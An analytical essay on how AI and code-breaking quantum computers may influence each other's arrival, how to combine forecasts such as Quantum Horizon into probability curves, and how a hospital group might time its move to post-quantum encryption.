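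A few forecasts of very capable AI will resolve soon. Anthropic has said it expects AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. The 2022 tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

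## Whether progress in one technology brings the other closer

Separate forecasts for AGI and for a code-breaking quantum computer don't show how likely the two are to arrive together. If AI can do much of the work of quantum engineers, an early AGI makes an early quantum computer more likely. Progress in quantum computing seems to do much less to bring AGI closer, because quantum computers are poorly suited to training AI models.

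### How language models redesigned quantum circuits

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, descriptions of eight circuits that do routine jobs inside larger quantum algorithms (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*). Claude wrote each design as a program. An automatic evaluator tested the design, scored it by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of Toffoli gates (lower is better), and returned the score so that Claude could try again. This works because the circuits compute ordinary functions, so an ordinary computer can test them on one input at a time.

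Quantum circuits are hard to design partly because erasing intermediate results would spoil the superposition. The circuit has to reverse the steps that produced those results instead, and earlier designs often stored a record of every step to do this. In one task, Claude worked for 53 hours and found a way to infer past steps from the numbers still in the machine, so the circuit no longer needs the record.

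Seven of the eight new circuits needed fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best published designs. A combined measure of qubits and gates fell by a factor of 4.1 for a chemistry routine and by more than 9,100 for a decoder used in a proposed optimisation algorithm, according to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*. The decoder's qubit count fell from about 190,000 to 2,395. The earlier decoder design had probably received little attention, since it left so much room for improvement.

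Researchers have worked on elliptic-curve circuits for much longer, and the result there depends on the choice of baseline. The table compares circuits for adding two points on a 256-bit curve, the step that Shor's algorithm repeats. The first three rows use figures from Tuổi Trẻ's *Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu cổng tính toán*, and the last comes from a public contest described by Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) in *ECDSA.Fail*.

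| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 838 | 69.5 million | 58 billion |
| Claude | 935 | 4.0 million | 3.7 billion |
| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |
| Contest leader, July 2026 | 1,151 | 1.3 million | 1.5 billion |

Claude's circuit has about one-seventeenth as many gates as the design by Luo and colleagues, but 12% more qubits. Schrottenloher's earlier design scores about a quarter lower than Claude's on the evaluator's measure, where lower is better. Claude's circuit is therefore an advance mainly for builders who are very short of qubits.

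More than a hundred people and their AI agents took part in the contest. They produced a circuit that needs 86% fewer resources than the starting circuit, but only half fewer than the circuit Google described in March and withheld. A variant that fits into the complete attack needs about a third fewer resources than Google's. These comparisons are rough because the circuits don't do exactly the same job. Still, the contestants had passed Google's level by July, which suggests that keeping a circuit secret gains defenders little time once others know what is possible.

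### Faster attacks from a machine of the same size

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used language models to redesign the main circuit for factoring a 2048-bit number. Their most efficient design needs 2,433 logical qubits and 0.98 billion Toffoli gates, while the most efficient version of Gidney's 2025 circuit needs 1,691 logical qubits and 4.71 billion Toffoli gates. The new design needs 44% more qubits, but the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates is 70% lower.

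The smallest design matters more for the date of the first attack. Li and colleagues' smallest design uses 1,306 logical qubits, compared with 1,323 for Gidney's on the same accounting. If the number of physical qubits fell in proportion, the first attack would come one to two and a half weeks earlier at the hardware growth rates assumed above (a doubling every one to two and a half years). Halving the number of physical qubits needed would bring it forward by one to two and a half years. Builders could also use part of the reduction in gates to run fewer magic-state factories, so the real effect may be somewhat larger.

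Testing AI-designed circuits on sample inputs can also miss rare failures. Li and colleagues' circuit has around a one in ten billion chance of overflowing, which is too small for random tests to detect, so they calculated a limit on the risk instead. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) goes further and has AI agents supply a formal proof with each circuit. The proofs also let the agents use methods that the faster tests can't handle, which reduced the resources needed for one arithmetic circuit by 11%.

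None of the eight circuits from October has run on quantum hardware. AI-generated circuits for simulating a drug molecule have run on it, according to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers* (2026), but such circuits can be small enough for today's machines.

### AI decoders and laser control

Better decoders could save more hardware than better circuits. Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026) describes a neural-network decoder that cut error rates by up to a factor of 17 compared with existing decoders and ran thousands of times faster. If a new decoder cut Willow's 2024 error rate by a factor of 17 without changing Λ, storing a logical qubit with one error in a million cycles would take 721 physical qubits instead of 1,457. The real saving would be smaller, because the factor of 17 is a best case and Google already used a neural network to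 decode the Willow data.

NVIDIA and QuEra built a decoder that takes less than a millisecond, while the method they tested it against takes tens of milliseconds. That speed would suit neutral atoms, whose correction cycles are slow, but the companies demonstrated the decoder only at distance 3. Researchers also use language models to look for better codes and for circuits that operate on encoded qubits. IBM Research's *Can LLMs discover quantum error correction codes?* reports 465 candidate codes, though candidates must still be shown to be practical on real hardware. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, Lahiri and Marquardt (2026) checked each of their AI-designed circuits against every fault in their error model.

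AI can also help run quantum computers. QuEra's computers control atoms with lasers, and if a laser drifts too far from its frequency, the computer stops until a specialist resets it. Four specialists spent about three weeks writing a recovery program that could handle only the faults they had listed, according to BitMat's *QuEra automatizza con Anthropic un sistema laser per computer quantistici*. Claude then experimented on a test bench and wrote a program that succeeded in 695 of 700 trials, according to The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process*. QuEra's engineers set the limits and checked each step.

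QuEra's 256-qubit machine was already available more than 99% of the time, so faster recovery can raise availability by less than one percentage point. Faster recovery will matter more on larger machines, which have more lasers, and at customers' sites, where specialists are further away.

### What software can't remove

Better software reduces the number of qubits a machine needs, but engineers still have to build them. Superconducting chips need very few fabrication defects and have to run close to absolute zero, and each added qubit brings more wiring and heat. AI can propose a chip layout in hours, but making and testing the chip takes far longer.

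The bursts of errors on Google's chips are a good example. Each burst affects too many qubits at once for the code to correct. *Beyond NISQ* (2025) reports that the bursts came every ten seconds until Google changed the physical design of the qubits, which reduced them to about one an hour. Another proposal is to put the computer deep underground, away from the cosmic-ray particles that can cause bursts.

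Neutral-atom machines have different limits. They lose atoms and need more lasers as they grow. Quantum Zeitgeist's *QuEra Says 2025 Is Turning Point In Neutral Atoms* reports that researchers kept an array of 3,000 atoms running for over two hours in 2025. The small atom-based design for breaking an elliptic-curve key would have to run for 264 days.

Amdahl's law applies to quantum engineering as it does to AI research. Suppose a CRQC is twelve years away and a third of that time would go to design and analysis. Even if an AI did that part instantly, eight years of building and testing would remain. AGI could shorten those years too, by choosing better experiments or running laboratories, but the equipment and materials it needed would still take time to arrive.

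### Why quantum computers won't soon speed up AI training

Companies train large language models on trillions of words, and a quantum computer would have to load this data before using it. The usual method is a quantum lookup table, which in its simplest form takes about one Toffoli gate per entry. The machine in Gidney's RSA estimate performs roughly 10,000 Toffoli gates a second. At that speed, reading a trillion entries once would take about three years. Some designs need fewer gates, but they use many more qubits.

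Reading out the results is also difficult. A trained model consists of billions of numbers or more, but measuring a quantum state returns only a sample from it, so the machine would have to repeat the calculation a great many times to recover all the numbers.

Quantum computers are also slow. One AI chip does roughly a quadrillion (10¹⁵) arithmetic operations a second, or about 100 billion for each Toffoli gate on Gidney's machine. An algorithm such as Grover's, which reduces N steps to about √N, helps only if the problem is large enough to make up for this. If the ordinary computer does c steps a second and the quantum computer does q, the two take equally long when √N = c/q, and the time they both take is

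break-even time = c / q²

With c at 10¹⁵ and q at 10⁴, the break-even time is 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. On any shorter job, a single AI chip is faster. Against 10,000 chips, the break-even time rises to about 3,200 years. A quantum computer ten times faster would reduce it to 32 years, which is still far too long. These figures understate the break-even time because they count each of the quantum computer's steps as a single gate.

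A much larger speed-up would change this, but it seems to need a special kind of problem. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports a proof that a quantum algorithm can read its input exponentially fewer times than a classical one only if the problem has structure. Shor's algorithm uses such structure, in the form of repeating remainders. Nobody has found anything comparable in the text and images used to train AI. The proof covers only how often an algorithm reads its input, so it doesn't rule out every other kind of advantage.

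The best case for quantum computers helping AI involves problems with little input and a great deal of calculation. One is finding the lowest energy of FeMoco, a cluster of iron and sulphur atoms in the enzyme that lets bacteria turn nitrogen into ammonia. Researchers have cut the estimated number of Toffoli gates needed from about 50 trillion in 2017 to 340 million. At 10,000 gates a second, the calculation would take nine or ten hours. AI models trained on many such results could predict the behaviour of new molecules and materials. AI might also discover a new quantum algorithm for training models.

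Better chemistry data would mainly improve AI at chemistry, which is only a small part of what AGI requires. The quantum computer would also have to be built first. If AGI arrives by 2035, quantum computing will probably have contributed very little to it.

### Money, chips and governments

The two technologies also depend on some of the same investors, suppliers and governments. QuEra raised more than $230 million from investors including Google, SoftBank and NVIDIA, all of which have far larger interests in AI. If investors lost confidence in AI, these companies might have less to spend on quantum computing. But an AI boom could also hurt quantum companies by drawing away money and engineers.

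Quantum researchers use AI chips to train decoders and simulate errors. In November 2026, IBM, AMD and Oak Ridge National Laboratory connected IBM's quantum computers to a supercomputer built with AMD's AI chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform*. A shortage of these chips would therefore slow both fields, though probably AI much more. American export controls cover advanced AI chips, quantum computers and some quantum-computer cooling equipment, so tighter rules could slow both technologies in China, or lead China to spend more on making its own.

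The US government also funds work that combines the two. Its Genesis Mission gave $12 million to a Harvard-led project on AI for error correction, and the project's partners include Anthropic and NVIDIA. A related competition aims for 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations by late 2028. Google's smaller circuit for breaking an elliptic-curve key needs 12 times as many logical qubits and 900 times as many hard operations, so a machine that met the competition's target would still fall far short of running it.

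### The chance that both arrive by 2035

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI and a CRQC each have a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. If the events are independent, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If neither happens without the other, it is 30%. In the middle row, a CRQC has a 45% chance if AGI arrives by then. Its chance without AGI must be about 24% to keep its overall chance at 30%.

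| Relationship | Both | AGI only | CRQC only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9% | 21% | 21% | 49% |
| Partly linked | 13.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 53.5% |
| Fully linked | 30% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The hardware obstacles make the bottom row implausible. The AGI's arrival date also matters, because it would have seven years to help build a quantum computer if it arrived in 2028 but only one if it arrived in 2034.

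The link doesn't affect a plan that depends on only one of the events. The chance of a CRQC is 30% in every row, so anyone who used that figure to set a deadline for replacing encryption can keep the deadline. The link matters when both events would draw on the same staff or money. A bank with enough staff and money for either an emergency replacement of its encryption or a rapid reorganisation around AI, but not both, has a 9% chance of needing both in the first row and a 30% chance in the last. The link also matters to an investor who backs both technologies in the hope that at least one arrives, because the chance of that falls from 51% to 30%.

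AI can also threaten encryption without a quantum computer. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find a better attack on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026). The attack recovers a key for a reduced test version in under four hours on one server. The full-size versions remain impractical to break, and the attack affects no system in use. But an organisation that expects much more capable AI has a reason to make its new encryption easy to replace, even if it thinks a CRQC is decades away.

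## Turning the evidence into probabilities

A planner can combine measurements, surveys and track records into a curve that gives the chance of either technology arriving by various dates. This evidence doesn't establish the arrival date, and the sources disagree too much for a planner to rely on only one. The arithmetic is simple, but the choices behind it can change the resulting probabilities by a factor of three.

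### A procedure in six steps

1. Write down the event, including how anyone would confirm it and any limit on time or cost.
2. List the lines of evidence, and group together those that rely on the same data.
3. For each group, estimate the chance that the event will have happened by each of three dates.
4. Give each group a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%, and take the weighted average at each date.
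5. Keep some probability for arrival much later or never.
6. Report the whole curve, and show how it changes with other reasonable weights.

In the first step, describing what a machine must do is safer than describing how large it must be. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2022) treated 4,100 logical qubits as the point at which a quantum computer could break 2048-bit RSA. Gidney's 2025 design needs about 1,400, so a machine could break RSA long before it reached 4,100. The wording also has to be easy to follow. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that panelists probably misread a long, complex question about how the panel would vote in 2030.

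Planners rarely have a good basis for choosing the weights. 80,000 Hours describes several groups of expert AGI forecasters, each with different weaknesses and none especially reliable. Equal weights are a reasonable start, provided the planner then tries others.

The fifth step lowers the whole curve. If a planner assigns a 10% probability to "never" (an illustrative figure) and the evidence otherwise gives 60% by 2050, the probability by 2050 falls to 0.9 × 60%, or 54%.

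### Why the curve should be broad

In his Forethought essay on timelines, Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines for AI, rather than short or long ones. Anyone with a narrow range must believe that equally well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, yet those people should turn out to be closer to the truth about half the time.

Forecasters' predictions also overlap more than their medians suggest. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each drew a probability curve for when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but Ord points out that the curves had a lot in common. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. On such a curve, transformation within a few years is a serious possibility and a wait of ten or twenty years is more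 likely, so people who emphasise one or the other may not disagree.

This argument has limits, because some forecasters know more than others, and someone who widens their range at every disagreement will react too slowly when new evidence narrows the date. But people's ranges are usually too narrow, as Carlini's test of 90% ranges showed. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project allowed for this in August 2026. The group's model gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance of arrival after January 2035.

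### What goes into the Quantum Horizon forecast

*Quantum Horizon*, a June 2026 preprint by Gershteyn and Alber, is a good test of the procedure because it reports results for several weights. It puts the chance of a quantum computer that can break Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures at about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Its 80% range for the arrival date is roughly 2032 to 2060.

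Gershteyn and Alber combine expert surveys with a hardware model. In the model, the largest machine doubles in size every 1 to 2.5 years, and the number of qubits needed halves every 4 to 20 years. A working fault-tolerant machine arrives 2 to 12 years after a machine has enough qubits. They ran many simulations with values from these ranges. They gave the surveys and the model equal weight because they had no principled reason to prefer either.

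With a weight of 25% on the surveys, the chance by 2035 is about 8%. With 75%, it is about 24%. These two results are enough to work out what each source gives separately. If S is the probability from the surveys and H the probability from the hardware model, then

0.25 S + 0.75 H = 8%

0.75 S + 0.25 H = 24%

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that S is 32 points higher than H. The solution is S = 32% and H = 0, although H could be as high as 1% because the published figures are rounded. The headline figure of one in six is therefore just the survey figure halved, because Gershteyn and Alber chose equal weights.

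The published medians allow a similar calculation for 2050, and the surveys' central date of about 2038–2040 gives a rough split between the probabilities of arrival before and after 2040. Figures marked "about" in the table are estimates made this way.

| Source or blend | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys alone | About 32% | About 50% | About 80% |
| Hardware model alone | About 0% | About 10% | About 40% |
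| 25% weight on surveys | 8% | About 20% | 50% |
| Equal weights | 16% | 30% | 60% |
| 75% weight on surveys | 24% | About 40% | About 70% |

The weight changes the 2035 figure by a factor of 3 but the 2050 figure by a factor of only 1.4. A planner can therefore rely on this forecast more for 2050 than for 2035.

The zero for 2035 follows from the ranges in the hardware model. Even at the model's fastest rates, closing the gap between today's machines and the smallest published requirement takes about seven years. The shortest lag adds two more, which brings the date to about 2035, and any slower combination gives a later date. Different assumptions can give a very different result. For example, Project Eleven (2026), a company that works on protecting cryptocurrencies from quantum attack, has a model with a baseline date of 2033 and a range from 2030 (optimistic) to 2042 (pessimistic). If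 we treat 2033 as a median for illustration, blending this model equally with the surveys gives a probability of more than 41% by 2035.

The result also depends on which survey figure is used. Mosca and Piani published a range of 28–49% for ten years, and 32% is near the bottom of it. Using 49% would raise the equal-weight result to about 25%. The surveys are also about RSA, whereas *Quantum Horizon* is about elliptic-curve keys, which are easier to break, so the surveys' figure is probably too low for that event.

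Neither author lists a post in quantum computing. Gershteyn is chief executive of ImmuVia and chairs the Ajax Biomedical Foundation, and Alber founded Sataresse AI. Both disclose that they have held cryptocurrencies. Their code is public and they are open about the effect of the weights, so others can check the calculation without relying on their credentials. Their lack of experience in the field matters more for the ranges they assumed, such as the lag of 2 to 12 years, which they acknowledge nobody has measured.

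### Why 2046 is a poor planning date

With equal weights, the combined median of about 2046 falls between the surveys' peak and the hardware model's later peak. To simplify, suppose the surveys gave exactly 2039 and the model exactly 2052. The cumulative probability would jump to 50% in 2039, stay there for 13 years, and jump to 100% in 2052. Any year in between would count as a median, even though the probability of arrival in those years would be zero.

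The real distributions are spread out and overlap, so a machine could arrive in 2046, but that year is not likely according to either source. An organisation that finished its preparations in 2046 would be about seven years late if the surveys are right and about six years early if the model is. The median also moves from about 2050 to about 2041 as the weight on the surveys rises from 25% to 75%.

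### One fast and one slow view of AGI

The same method works for AGI, although the sources need more adjustment because they forecast different events. Kokotajlo's curve for AI that matches top human experts can serve as the fast view. It gives a 63% chance by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037.

The forecasts of LEAP's experts, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, can represent the slow view. Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, they put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

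The shared event used here is that a system meeting LEAP's definition is on sale, whether or not the panel has agreed that it exists. LEAP's dates should therefore move earlier, because experts need time to notice and agree. Kokotajlo's dates should move earlier because LEAP's standard is lower than "top human experts", but later because a company also has to sell the system at limited cost and because his curve may assume that nobody slows AI development down. For illustration, the table moves LEAP's dates one year earlier and Kokotajlo's two years later.

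| View or blend (all figures illustrative) | By end of 2032 | By end of 2038 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast view | 50% | 76% | 87% |
| Slow view | 8% | 20% | 41% |
| 25% weight on fast view | 19% | 34% | 53% |
| Equal weights | 29% | 48% | 64% |
| 75% weight on fast view | 40% | 62% | 76% |

The 8% is a guess, because the published LEAP figures start at 2039, and the 87% is estimated from the upper end of Kokotajlo's 80% interval. Weighting the two views equally leaves 36% for arrival after 2050 or never. The blend reaches 50% around 2040, about eight years after the fast view does and more than fifteen years before the slow view does, so its median is again a date that neither side favours.

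The adjustments matter about as much as some disagreements between experts. Without the two-year delay to Kokotajlo's dates, the equal-weight figure for 2032 would be about 36% instead of 29%. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares 15 forecasts under one definition of AGI but concedes that the definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

The result also depends on which slow forecast is used. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (April 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and noted that most people in the world would find even that aggressive. Using his forecast instead of LEAP's would raise the equal-weight figure for 2050 to roughly 70%. All these forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic, after which the AI Futures Project moved its dates much earlier.

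### Averaging probabilities, dates or odds

Both examples average the probabilities at each date, which preserves the disagreement between the sources. Averaging the dates themselves would lose it. The average of 2039 and 2052 is 2045.5, and a forecaster who drew a single peak there would be most confident about a period that isn't the most likely in either source.

Averaging dates also makes the result too narrow because it leaves out the differences between experts. Murphy and colleagues found that these differences account for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts. If, for example, each expert's curve has a standard deviation of 10 years and the centres of the curves also have a standard deviation of 10 years, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 years. Averaging the dates would leave only the 10 years of individual uncertainty.

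Some forecasters prefer to average odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They multiply the odds from two sources and take the square root. If the surveys give 32% and the hardware model gives 1%, the result is about 6%, compared with 16.5% for the ordinary average. If the model gives 0.1%, the result falls to about 2%, while the ordinary average barely changes. Averaging odds treats a probability near zero as very strong evidence, which is reasonable when that probability rests on strong grounds, such as a physical limit. In *Quantum Horizon* the near-zero figure comes from assumed ranges, so the ordinary average is safer.

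### Counting the same evidence twice

The quantum surveys and the hardware model are not fully independent, because the surveyed experts also follow hardware results, such as Willow's, and resource estimates, such as Gidney's. Raising the survey figure because of those results would count them twice. Gershteyn and Alber avoid a related mistake by describing their forecast as a blend of two sources rather than as one source confirming the other.

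Kokotajlo was less careful in August when he wrote that his group's three methods had given basically the same answer "independently". The methods use different data, but they all feed into the same model of AI progress, so a mistake in that model would affect all three answers.

If the errors of n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

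independent forecasts. For ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.6, an illustrative figure, that is about 1.6. A long list of experts who have read the same papers may therefore add little to the first two.

Forecasters can also count the same doubts twice. Someone might divide the path to AGI into ten steps, give each a 60% chance, and multiply them to get 0.6%. The multiplication is valid only if each 60% assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Success at early steps often makes later ones easier, and another route may avoid a step altogether, so the true chance could be many times higher.

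A result of 0.6% also looks far more exact than the guesses behind it. "About one in six, and between 8% and 24% depending on the weights" is a better summary of *Quantum Horizon*'s estimate for 2035 than "16%". The range leaves out errors in the surveys and the model, so it is not a confidence interval.

### How far news should move the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how to change a probability when new evidence arrives:

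new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the forecast event is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event isn't. *Quantum Horizon* gives a 16% chance of a code-breaking machine by 2035, which is odds of 0.19. Suppose that within a year a company builds a machine with ten times as many qubits as Google's Willow chip and the same suppression factor. For illustration, say the chance of this was 60% if a code-breaking machine will exist by 2035 and 30% if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the odds double to 0.38 and the probability rises to 28%.

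If the company had been almost certain to succeed either way, the same result would be much weaker evidence. The table compares the two cases, again with illustrative numbers.

| Hardware record | Chance if a CRQC comes by 2035 | Chance if it doesn't | New estimate if the record happens | New estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In doubt | 60% | 30% | 28% | 10% |
| Widely expected | 95% | 90% | 17% | 9% |

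The expected record raises the estimate by only one point because the forecaster had already allowed for it. Its failure to appear would lower the estimate by more. In both rows, the two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, average out to the original 16%. A surprising record doesn't always change the estimate, however. If the record is equally unlikely whether or not the forecast event happens, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays the same.

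*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes how a forecaster at Redwood Research raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. When Claude Opus 4.5 and an OpenAI model exceeded his expectations, he changed his view only a little, because some models are bound to be large jumps. When the next Claude model exceeded them again, he changed it more. He had also seen AI systems complete software projects that would take people months. By Bayes' rule, his update implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 for all this evidence together. He calls his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", so the direction of the change is more informative than its exact size.

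People can also assign different likelihood ratios to the same news. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about AGI partly because Erdil considers benchmarks a weaker sign of progress toward it than Lifland does. A record score should therefore shift Lifland's forecast more than Erdil's, even if both expected the same score.

If a forecaster can predict which way their next update will go, they should make that update now. FutureSearch applies this test to AGI forecasts. Everyone on its chart who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. That doesn't prove they were slow to react, since they could all have been responding to the same surprising models. Many of them had also moved to later dates the year before.

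Time passing without an arrival is also evidence. Kokotajlo's curve gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current presidential term and 35% in the next. If the current term ends without it and nothing else has changed, the chance of arrival by January 2033 falls from 63% to 35/72, or 49%. New data should make forecasts more precise on average, but some data can make them less precise. The AI Futures Project notes that slower progress could make its forecasters less certain about when the automated coder will arrive, because it would spread the probability over more future years.

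Bayes' rule also shows why a forecaster should avoid a probability of exactly zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could change the forecast.

### Are such numbers empty?

Decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a firm could spend £1 million now to prevent a £10 million loss if a CRQC arrives by 2035 (both figures are illustrative). If it cares only about the average cost, refusing to spend makes sense only if it thinks the chance of a CRQC by then is below 10%. A sceptic may object that a probability built from guesses and arbitrary weights has no content, and that admitting that nobody knows would be more honest, but the firm still has to decide whether to spend the money.

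People who admit they don't know what will happen still have to choose how to act. In an example from Forethought's essay, a mayor hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt, so the mayor carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because the uncertainty about AI will probably last until the event, when only crude responses will be possible.

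The sceptic is right that a decision can imply a badly founded probability. Writing the probability down doesn't improve it, but it does let other people see the assumption and challenge it. Often a rough figure is enough. At every weight from 25% to 75% in *Quantum Horizon*, protection is worth buying if it costs 5% of the loss it would prevent, and not worth buying if it costs 30%. If it costs 10%, the decision depends on how far the firm trusts the surveys over the hardware model, so the firm should look into that disagreement.

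## Deciding when to replace encryption

An organisation that relies on encryption needs to know how long its secrets must last, how long replacing its encryption will take, and how likely a CRQC is to arrive within those periods. A broad probability curve is good enough for the last of these, so the organisation doesn't need to know the year it will arrive.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, an attacker records encrypted traffic, together with the key exchange that set up its temporary key, and decrypts it once a CRQC exists. The sender can't prevent this by re-encrypting its files, because the attacker already has a copy.

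The US National Security Agency (NSA) says attackers are already collecting data this way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Outsiders can't easily check the claim because copying traffic leaves no trace the sender would notice. Medical records are an obvious target because they stay sensitive for decades. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* adds faces and fingerprints, which, unlike passwords, people can't change after a leak.

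Some encryption can stay as it is. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considers its approved symmetric methods strong enough if they offer at least 128 bits of security, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. An archive encrypted this way on a hospital's own disks therefore needs no change, unless a public-key method protects its key.

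### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, who co-writes the Global Risk Institute's survey, proposed a simple test. An organisation has a problem if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y the number of years its migration to new encryption will take, and z the number of years until a CRQC exists.

A hypothetical hospital group must keep its records secret for 25 years, and its migration will take six years, from the start of 2027 to the end of 2032. Together these come to 31 years, so if a CRQC arrives before 2058, some records could be decrypted while they still need to be secret.

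Since nobody knows z, the inequality can't give a yes or no. But if F(t) is the cumulative probability that a CRQC exists by date t, the group can calculate two chances:

chance that a captured record becomes readable too soon = F(date sent + secrecy period)

chance that forgery becomes possible during the migration = F(date the migration ends)

The second formula has no secrecy period because a forger can do nothing until the quantum computer exists. Gershteyn and Alber use a version of Mosca's rule without this period for cryptocurrencies, where the main danger is forged payments.

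### What the hospital group risks

A record sent at the end of 2026 must stay secret until the end of 2051. On Gershteyn and Alber's curve, the chance of a CRQC by 2050 is about 60%. If somebody captures the record, it therefore has about a 60% chance of becoming readable while it is still sensitive.

Records sent later are at greater risk because their secrecy period ends later. One sent on the last day of the migration must stay secret until the end of 2057. The curve's 80% range ends around 2060, which implies about a 90% chance by then. A straight line between the two points gives roughly an 80% chance by 2057.

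The risk to signatures is much lower. The 80% range starts around 2032, so a CRQC has about a 10% chance of existing before the migration ends. If the group finished three years late, at the end of 2035, the chance would be about one in six. The delay wouldn't change the odds for records already sent, but it would add three years of vulnerable records, each with a better than 80% chance of becoming readable if captured.

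The Global Risk Institute's survey gives higher figures, with low and high averages of 28% and 49% for 2035. It has no figure for 2032, but in the 2024 survey the high average for five years ahead was about 40% of the high average for ten years ahead. If the newer answers follow the same pattern, the chance by the end of 2032 is very roughly 18–32%.

| Risk to the hospital group | Gershteyn and Alber | Global Risk Institute |
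|---|---|---|
| A captured record sent today becomes readable within 25 years | About 60% | Above the 51–70% given for 2040; perhaps 80% |
| A CRQC exists before a migration ending in 2032 is complete | About 10% | Roughly 18–32% |
| A CRQC exists before a migration ending in 2035 is complete | About 16% | 28–49% |

The two sources differ by a factor of two or three on signatures but much less on records. For data that must stay secret for 25 years, the choice of forecast hardly affects the decision.

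### The replacement methods

NIST published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two parties establish a shared key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The public key is roughly a long list of equations about secret numbers, with a small random error in each answer. School algebra would be enough to solve the equations if the answers were exact, but with the errors and hundreds of unknowns, no known method can solve them in a practical amount of time, even on a quantum computer.

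SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for much longer. Its disadvantage is that its signatures are large, up to 49,856 bytes according to Gershteyn and Alber.

According to Regenscheid (2026), a NIST presentation, the lattice methods run about as fast as the old ones but need more space. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve signature. A web server can easily handle the larger size, but devices on slow links may be unable to. Regenscheid gives GPS and messages between vehicles as examples.

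### What to replace first

The hospital group has to start with an inventory, because it probably doesn't know everywhere it uses public-key cryptography. Some of it is in websites and email, and some is inside scanners and building systems bought from suppliers. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, should make this easier. It requires federal agencies to publish guidance by March 2027 on the "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of a product's cryptography that software can check automatically. Hospitals could then ask their suppliers for these lists.

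Key exchange for long-lived secrets comes next, because new encryption can't protect a record that an attacker has already copied. Links that carry whole records between hospitals, laboratories and cloud storage should change before those that carry appointment reminders. If the group changed its main links by the end of 2028 instead of 2032, it would protect four more years of records. Older systems may first need TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, because the post-quantum methods for web traffic are designed for it.

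The group can replace most signatures later, but not those in devices that are hard to update. Many devices use a key built into the hardware to check new software. The NSA warns that owners may be unable to change such keys after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. An attacker who could forge the manufacturer's signature might install their own software on an infusion pump.

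For such a device, the migration ends only when the hospital retires it. If a scanner is bought in 2027 and used until 2042, the chance that a CRQC appears during its life is about 36%, not 10%. The group should therefore ask for post-quantum signatures in its purchase contracts from 2027, even if it doesn't replace its other signatures until 2031. It can keep older devices on a separate part of the network.

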